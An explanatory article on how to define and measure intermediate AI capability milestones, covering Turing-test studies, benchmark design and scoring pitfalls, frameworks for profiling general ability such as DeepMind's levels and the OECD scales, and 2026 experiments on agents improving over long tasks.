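# Setting and measuring AI capability milestones short of human-level conversation

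## What an intermediate milestone is and why one test of conversation is not enough

An intermediate milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a defined level of performance in a particular ability, such as learning from experience, sustaining a dialogue or using software tools. It has a test and a pass mark, and a system can reach it before matching people across the full range of abilities. Researchers use milestones to track progress, developers cite them when they release a model, and forecasters estimate when a system will reach one.

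Intermediate milestones appeal partly because the end point is vague. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of human ability, had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought so too. Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. The term also conflates the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

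### Turing's game

For decades the best-known measure of machine intelligence was conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The original game therefore included a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. Most later versions drop the comparison between a man and a woman and ask the interrogator to tell a human from a machine.

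Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. People have used this forecast as a pass mark, though he did not offer it as one. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, and some observers counted that as a pass.

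Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a two-person version in which the judge talks to a single partner for five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for human 67% of the time. GPT-4 passed if the threshold is Turing's figure or chance (50%), but not if passing means being taken for human as often as people are.

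Their next study, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, returned to the three-player format and left less room for that dispute. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel were randomly assigned to be judges or human witnesses. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, not significantly more or less often than the people. A repeat with newer judges, fifteen-minute chats and GPT-5 had similar results.

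This is a clear pass, but it settles little about memory, learning or action. Most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They read typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Such a chat doesn't require a machine to recall last week's conversation or improve at a task with practice. Judges could ask anything, so one could in principle have taught the machine a new card game and watched it play, but most didn't use their five minutes that way. Turing left out action on purpose, writing that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". His rule avoids penalizing a machine for failing at beauty contests and foot races, but it also excludes practical tasks such as booking a train ticket. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

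The result also depended on instructing the models to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fell from 73% to 36%, and LLaMa from 56% to 38%.

Failing the test is even less informative than passing it. In the same experiments, judges picked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A test that scores these two programs about the same misses nearly all the progress made between them. Turing anticipated this problem. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. His answer covers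 only machines that pass, and doesn't address the decades in which machines failed while getting better at other things.

### The parts of a milestone

Most disputes over Turing's game concern details that nobody set beforehand, such as the pass mark and the instructions to the machine. A usable milestone sets them in advance. It first defines the construct, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure, as distinct from the score. It then specifies the tasks and how the testers chose them. Competition problems for students without calculators, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them predicts little about harder arithmetic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method). They found that 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their items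 solely from readily available datasets.

The harness is the software around a model: its instructions, memory, tools and retry rules. It can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the organisers' standard harness. The AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a milestone names only the model, either score could be reported as the result.

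A milestone also needs a scoring rule for single tasks, a pass mark for the whole set, and a human baseline that describes the people and their conditions. These descriptions often lack detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports of benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people, although a person given an hour can score differently from a person given ten seconds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the testing conditions.

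A milestone also needs to specify the number of attempts, because this can produce very different scores from the same level of skill. If a system completes a task in half its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Pass@3 suits discovery, where one success may be enough, while pass^3 suits tasks like paying bills, which an assistant has to get right every time.

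Finally, somebody has to check whether the milestone was met, preferably someone who has no stake in the result and has recordings of the runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, has evaluators define a correct answer and set the rules for judges before the run, when nobody yet knows whom those choices will favour.

### A worked example: using a web browser

"Can use a web browser" is too vague to be a good test. Two strangers could watch the same recording and disagree, one saying the system passed because it found the right page, the other saying it failed because it never pressed "Save". The following version is specific enough that they would agree.

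| Part | What the milestone states |
|---|---|
| Construct | Carrying out everyday errands on websites from a written request |
| Tasks | The 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, on resettable copies of a shop, its administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map |
| Harness and tools | One named model version that can click, type and scroll and keeps written notes; no outside internet; at most 25 actions per task |
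| Scoring rule | A task counts if the final answer or the state of the site meets the request, whatever the wording |
| Pass mark | 55 tasks, or one third |
| Human baseline | 78% for people on WebArena, the larger set of 812 tasks |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Who checks | An automatic checker, then independent people who review every recorded failure |

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under similar conditions. After human review, it had completed 57 tasks, or 34.55%, which meets the milestone. When the same runs were scored by the automatic checker alone, the count was 43 tasks, or 26.06%, too few to meet it. The checker had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format and missed changes that the system had made. It also exaggerated how much worse GPT-5.5 did with 25 actions than with 15. The checker's count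 fell from 49 tasks to 43, while the reviewers' count fell from 58 to 57.

Other audits have found the same weakness. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In one case, the system had correctly listed five book recommendations. In another, its search had been blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep bots out. Neither team checked for runs wrongly recorded as successes, so their corrections could only raise scores. A stricter milestone would have people review a sample of successes too.

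Having another language model do the review saves labour, but that model also makes mistakes. In *StructAgent* (2026), such a judge agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 browser runs. *WebForge* (2026), the source of the human baseline above, cites a study in which a GPT-4o judge agreed with people only 68% of the time.

Changing the harness can also change whether a model passes. If the pass mark were slightly higher, at 60 tasks, GPT-5.5 would fail with 57 but pass with 63 once the testers added a short written guide to the useful menus and fields. That difference is statistically weak, because the sampling error on a score of 57 out of 165 is about seven percentage points either way. When a score is this close to the mark, testers should repeat the test before anyone announces the result.

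The number of attempts matters more here than the guide does. Fourteen tasks succeeded only without the guide, twenty only with it, and 43 both times. Counting a task if either run succeeded gives 77 tasks, or 47%; requiring both gives 26%. (The runs were not pure repeats, since one had the guide, but the spread gives an idea of the stakes.)

On another set of web tasks, *WebRetriever* (2026) reports an average success rate of 21.1% for basic navigation and 11.8% when the system must also extract and combine the information it finds. Reaching the right page and answering the question are separate milestones. Setting the pass mark at the human baseline of 78% would hide partial progress, because every result so far would count as a failure.

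Live websites are more realistic than private copies, but they change. *WebForge* cites a figure that 12% of one sample of live-site tasks expired within a year. For a milestone that people will want to check again in three years, fixed copies seem the better choice, with a live test alongside. None of these scores shows the limit of current systems. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

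### How a score can mislead

Even a milestone with every part in place can give a false reading, and four terms cover the usual reasons.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a system's best performance. For example, the persona in the Turing test doubled GPT-4.5's score without any change to the model. When elicitation is weak, a failure may reflect the testers' effort more than the system's ability.

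Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, was probably contaminated, since models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind. They advise test-makers to keep some items secret. A system with web access can also look up answers during the test, which is why the browser milestone excludes the outside internet.

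A test is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. If five models all score between 98% and 99% on an arithmetic test, the ranking among them means almost nothing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) screen for saturation in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by excluding any benchmark on which the best model barely beats the median one, which removed four of 56. A saturated test can still be used to check whether a system has met a milestone, but not to measure how far past it the system has gone.

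Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. In one item from a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings of 53 models by accuracy on this benchmark were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other tests of bias.

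In the same analysis, model rankings agreed about as well between a "knowledge" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark as between two benchmarks with the same label. A shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. The analysis does not control for a general ability that might raise all scores, so it does not prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability in these models. Still, two milestones with different names may be a single milestone, and whoever sets them should have evidence that they differ.

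### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about milestones comes from several kinds of work. Conceptual frameworks, such as a profile of ten separate faculties, help identify the abilities a sweeping claim has left out, though they don't measure anything themselves. To establish cause and effect, experimenters need controlled tests, in which they vary one factor, such as access to earlier experience, and keep the rest constant. The drawback of these tests is that the setting is artificial.

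Timed comparison with people puts very different tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs, so researchers can track a trend over years. The scale's reliability depends on which people and tasks they choose. Observing systems in use shows how they handle conditions missing from laboratory tests, such as changing websites and impatient users, but nobody controls which tasks people hand over, and they may well keep back the ones they expect to go wrong. Forecasts are evidence about expectations rather than abilities, but they force people to say what they mean by a milestone, because each forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened.

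## Dividing general ability into parts and levels

Some researchers divide general ability into levels that a system reaches in order, while others list separate abilities and score each one. These frameworks are theoretical arguments about what to measure, which later measurements may support or undermine.

### Climbing by levels

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, planned a machine's education as a series of levels, like those of a computer game. They considered two abilities essential, communication and learning, and designed a text-only world to teach both. A scripted program, the Teacher, sets tasks for the machine, the Learner, and rewards it. At first the Learner earns rewards for repeating characters and words, then for issuing commands such as "I move". Later the commands have to work, so a Learner that tries to walk through a wall earns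 nothing. Later still, the Teacher asks for an apple, and the Learner has to move and look repeatedly until it finds one, though it can save time by asking for directions.

To compare Learners, Mikolov and colleagues proposed counting the new tasks that each completes in a fixed time. Scoring only the final behaviour would ignore how many attempts a machine needed, and would favour machines that memorize patterns from huge amounts of data. The test would also include surprises, so that a high score would reflect learning more than stored knowledge. For example, the Teacher might speak a new language, or a Learner that has never encountered the rules of commerce might have to buy and sell.

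The field then developed in a different order. In the roadmap, a machine learns to follow orders and ask questions before it reads large amounts of text. Large language models learned from large amounts of text first, and became fluent well before they could remember what they had learned from one day to the next. Levels that assume skills come in a particular order can misjudge a system that learns the advanced skill first.

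In 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested using lengths of time as the levels. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would recognize objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would write short articles and learn the rules of new games, and a one-month AGI would supervise large projects. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

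This scale rests on a conjecture that long tasks are the hardest for machines, partly because training on them takes more computing power and more time. If a system could do a month's programming but failed one-minute questions about a video, it would have no clear place on the scale. (Later measurements of time horizon keep the clock but cover a narrower range of tasks.)

Google DeepMind has a framework that rates an AI system's performance and generality separately. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance by comparing the system with people, and generality by the range of tasks on which it performs at that level. The paper places some well-known systems as follows.

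| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
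| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Deep Blue ranks three levels above ChatGPT in performance, although it can only play chess. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means only people who are literate and fluent in English.

To count as a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including some that involve learning new skills. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say what share counts as "most". They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent.

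Without a list of tasks, nobody can say exactly when a system has moved up a level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits definitions of AGI, adds that no set procedure governs changes to the levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality has only two values, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality instead, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. This would help track partial progress, since a system could improve at one task after another for years without leaving DeepMind's bottom level. But a count of tasks still doesn't show which abilities are missing.

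### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Three of the DeepMind researchers behind the levels later helped write a framework based on abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It draws on psychology and neuroscience to name ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

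Each faculty has finer divisions. Memory, for instance, includes prospective memory, such as remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop. Learning and memory are closely related, but they can fail separately. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction but loses it by the next day has failed at memory. A milestone for "learning from experience" should specify whether it covers learning, memory or both.

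The testing protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks secret, have an outside party audit the tasks and results, and vary the format because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

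Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of these adults have never written a program, so a system could outperform 80% of them at programming and still be useless to a software company. Comparing the system with skilled adults, as Levels of AGI does, avoids that problem but requires a different group of people for each skill, so the results wouldn't show how one ordinary adult would score across all the skills.

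A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample in each one. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Each of these three patterns could serve as a milestone, but the published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the framework has not yet placed a real one.

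Several of their caveats concern measurement. Poorly chosen tasks, tasks that fail to isolate a faculty, and randomness in a system's answers all add uncertainty. Testers also have to choose among different reasonable ways to combine many tasks into one score for a faculty. Some faculties have hardly any good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for outside teams to design tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

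The ten faculties exclude speed, which depends partly on hardware, and tendencies, such as how readily a system takes risks. Burnell and colleagues also do not yet know how a weakness in a given faculty affects practical work. They think a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long tasks, for example, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

### A score out of 100

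*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The paper scores real systems on ten broad domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

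| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests in this domain involve a delay. For example, the system might have to name a person it met yesterday, or follow a formatting rule that a user explained earlier in the week. Retrieval is a separate domain because a model can draw on what it learned in training without being able to add to it. For retrieval, both models scored four points for producing ideas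 and words quickly, and none for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

GPT-5 also missed one of the ten points for reasoning. It got full marks for deduction and planning but no credit for adaptation. The example test for adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the player is told only whether each choice was right or wrong and has to work out the unstated rule.

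The totals are less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available, so two assessors may get different totals. The scale also isn't based on a sample of people, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of adults. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten domains, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

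The scores are also dated. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zero for memory storage applies to models up to 2025, and current models would need to be tested separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions", in which a strong ability masks a weak one. A model that can take in a very long text may reread all of a project's files each time it starts work, which can look like remembering them. They object that rereading uses a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues would judge the same system by how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so rereading would count as memory as long as it worked.

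### Levels set by experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on policy, relies more on expert judgement. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. They used test results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, notably for social interaction and creativity.

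In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the experts rate AI as of November 2024 at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They rate it at level 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skills, so it has no equivalent of the last two.

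Each of these ratings gives the state of the art in its domain, so together they don't form a cognitive profile of any one system. For creativity, the example at level 3 is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models typically reach level 2.

The levels are also hard to compare across scales. Eliminating hallucinations is at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while critically evaluating knowledge is at level 3 of the metacognition scale, even though the two achievements overlap. The OECD says it may need to harmonize these levels. It also says the ratings cluster at levels 2 and 3 partly because the experts who wrote the scales put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore does not mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability.

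The OECD combines knowledge, learning and memory in one scale, which hides a weakness in AI systems. Its description of level 3 mentions that systems lack real-time learning, yet they still get a middling rating for the whole domain. Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory storage as a separate domain, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on it.

The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists updating the indicators as a priority for 2026. Until they are updated, their ratings show where experts placed AI two years ago.

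### What a total hides

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 90. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0 because one zero makes the product zero. The minimum is also 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example to warn against relying on their own total. A system with an overall score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

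Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these ways of combining scores as cases of a single formula, the generalized mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it gives the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, far below their arithmetic means.

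A problem with the stricter measure is that its result depends heavily on how it handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean exactly 0, but Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to prevent this and reports 16. Using one thousandth instead would have given about 31 from the same scores. The overall figure of 24 also depends on this choice.

Strict rules also exaggerate small improvements from a very low base. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54. Fourati argues that the figure of 24 fits better with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

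The result also depends on how finely a framework divides abilities. GPT-5 gets 60% for auditory processing, thanks to speech recognition and a fairly natural voice, but zero for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. If each of these were a separate domain, a rule based on the minimum would fail the system on all three, and it would also fail a tone-deaf person. The choice of domains matters too. GPT-5's average rises to 60% without speed, which Burnell and colleagues exclude from their list of faculties.

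A milestone can avoid most of these problems by setting a separate minimum for each relevant ability instead of using a total score. For example, a milestone for long-term assistants can require minimum levels of memory, planning and social understanding, and leave out musical ability.

### Whether human categories fit machines

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists call the positive manifold. The main objection to profiles based on human psychology is that abilities may not be correlated this way in machines. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a well-educated adult.

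If the objection is right, a high score in one ability no longer suggests a decent score in another, and it is harder to infer an ability from a test. For example, a person who hears four nonsense words and recites them in alphabetical order has shown some working memory. A language model can consult the words in its input at any time, so the same answer may reflect something else. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for machines.

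Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities with no human counterpart, such as taking in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They reply that the taxonomy is a practical starting point rather than a definitive account, and that it covers what a system can do, not how it does it. That is a fair defence of the list as a checklist, but it does not show that the ten faculties are separate in machines, or that a test designed for people measures the same faculty in machines.

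Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They agree that abilities depend on one another, but they measure each domain directly, so a strong result in mathematics does not raise the memory score. They also cite studies that found that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used to train them.

Such correlations suggest that abilities rise together in machines to some extent. This fits the finding by Desai and colleagues that model rankings agree about as well between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. But larger, better-trained models may simply do better on most tests, whatever the tests measure. And if every model scores zero on an ability, as both of these models did on memory storage, that ability cannot correlate with anything, so the models could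 all share that gap while their other scores rose together.

The objection also applies to Fourati's argument for strict averages, which relies partly on evidence that weak working memory or slow processing limits reasoning in people. Machines may not have the same bottlenecks. GPT-5's scores in mathematics suggest that a model can lack one ability without its others suffering, at least on short problems.

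The objection applies less to low scores than to high ones. If most adults can remember an instruction until the next day and a system can't, the system lacks something that people have, however its other abilities are organized. The test still has to give the system clear instructions and a real chance to store the information. A high score needs more supporting evidence, because the system may have reached it using a method that fails outside the test.

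### Abilities or real-world tasks

Steve Newman proposes defining milestones by real-world tasks instead. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, he argues that a milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on society, directly address the question of interest, and leave no room for trick solutions. Tests of abilities often address that question only indirectly. Chess seemed to require general reasoning until programs mastered it by searching through moves, and GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs.

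A loosely defined task can also make a poor milestone. "An AI publishes a book" would have been met in 1984, when a publisher brought out a book of prose and poetry by a simple program called Racter. The book appealed to readers because its author was a novelty.

Second Thoughts therefore suggests tasks with real stakes. In one, an AI decides whether to refund an upset customer and must resist manipulation, since the customer might, for example, claim to be a wizard whose spell compels the AI to pay. In another, an AI works as an executive assistant and must remember an employer's preferences and keep private information private. The paper also suggests measuring the share of requests for improvements to open-source software that an AI can handle without help.

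The software example shows the main weakness of such milestones, which Newman calls "self-polluting". Suppose a project has 1,000 open requests and a new AI can handle 300 of them. Programmers use it to complete those 300, but it can do almost none of the remaining 700. On the next test, its score falls towards zero although the AI is as good as before. A fixed set of old requests would avoid this, but the project's maintainers, who decide whether a solution is acceptable, can't be kept the same. The solutions may also end up in training data. Another option is to count how many completed requests AI handled on its own, but that measures the combined effect of all available systems, after a delay, and gives little information about any one of them.

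Newman concludes that only two of the proposed milestones seem to meet every requirement: excelling in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an exam, so it is open to the same doubts as the bar exam.

The OECD argues the opposite, because a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many to follow one by one, and most of them mix several abilities. If an AI assistant misses an appointment, it may have forgotten the date, misread the email or failed to plan for traffic. From the task result alone, a developer can't tell which problem to fix, and a forecaster can't tell which other jobs have the same obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues add that economic value is a poor guide to general intelligence, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions.

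In practice the two sides overlap. Second Thoughts chose its tasks to cover four abilities that language models then lacked: exploratory work, long-term memory, creative insight and robust reasoning. Burnell and colleagues consider it critical to test a system on the actual work before using it. Ability tests are more useful early on, because they can detect progress before a system is good enough for any job. Once someone claims that a system can do a job, it is better to test the system on that job.

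Evidence that ability scores predict success at tasks would connect the two approaches. The OECD (2026) has taken a step toward this by mapping its nine indicators to occupations. The Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the measure includes an index of the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires. However, this comparison relies on ratings of AI and occupations, not on watching systems do the work. A more direct check would score a dozen systems on memory, give them all the same month of assistant work, and see whether those with the lowest scores forget the most appointments.

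## Experiments on learning from experience

Researchers use "learning from experience" to describe at least four abilities, and a system can have one without the others. The first is improving within a single long task, as when a new bookkeeper spends an afternoon balancing a tangled account and checks the total after each correction. The second is carrying a lesson to a later task, as when she finishes the next account faster because she now knows where the firm keeps its invoices. The third is improving by repeating the same job or game, as when she closes the books more accurately in her tenth month than in her first. The fourth is discarding knowledge that no longer applies, such as where to find things in the old menus after the firm replaces its software.

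Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI systems can learn from experience. None of them retrained the model during the test, so a system could keep what it learned only in saved files, notes, or the model's context, which is the text it can consult as it works. Tests of dialogue cover recalling facts from a long conversation, but improving with experience is a stricter requirement.

### Improving within one long task

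The longest runs come from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's Seed research group. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on its own) can work on each task for at least 12 hours. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agent can run its own checks at any time, or submit its work to a separate judge program, which tests it on hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis.

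In one task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100, although only 27 versions raised it by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came after the judge's feedback identified the motion of the two colliding objects as the weakest component. The agent stopped rewriting the whole program and adjusted only that component, which raised the component's score from 64 to 89 in about an hour.

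Single runs like this one mix long plateaus with sudden jumps, but the average over all 134 tasks is smooth. *EdgeBench* fits it with a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β controls how steep the rise is. If the ceiling is 60, the midpoint is one hour and β is 1, the system has 30 points after one hour, 45 after three and 54 after nine. If β were 2, it would reach 54 points after three hours, but it would have 6 points after twenty minutes instead of 15.

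The paper derives this formula by modeling a task as many small pieces, each worth some points, in which finished pieces help the agent complete unfinished ones. Progress is therefore slow at the start, when little is finished, and near the end, when little is left. If x is the share of the points already earned, then dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x), whose solution is the log-sigmoid. The logarithm comes from a further assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. The derivation would fail for a task with a severe bottleneck, where most of the points depend on a single piece.

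The log-sigmoid fits very closely, with an average R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.998. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point, so a developer could use them to decide whether to continue a run. But the close fit is weak evidence for the derivation, because three other S-shaped curves did nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid.

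The curve also doesn't prove that the agents learned anything. A best-so-far score can't fall, and each new attempt is another chance to beat it, so an average of many such scores will rise smoothly even if every attempt is independent of the last.

The main evidence therefore comes from the comparison with independent restarts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously for 12 hours. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased between them, and the researchers kept the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. Luck could have raised the score in either condition, so the 6.9-point gap suggests that the agent benefited from what it retained as it worked.

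The agent kept its half-finished work as well as its notes on what it had learned, so it may have done better partly because it didn't have to start over. To separate the two effects, the researchers could add a third condition that erases the work but keeps the notes.

On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 also scored higher with a context window of one million tokens (words or parts of words) than with one of 200,000. The lead was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though both versions could save files.

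*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures speed as the points a model gains in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because the models' first attempts were about equally poor, averaging 7 out of 100. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those two models alone would imply a doubling every 74 days, but the three-month figure comes from a line through all the leading models.

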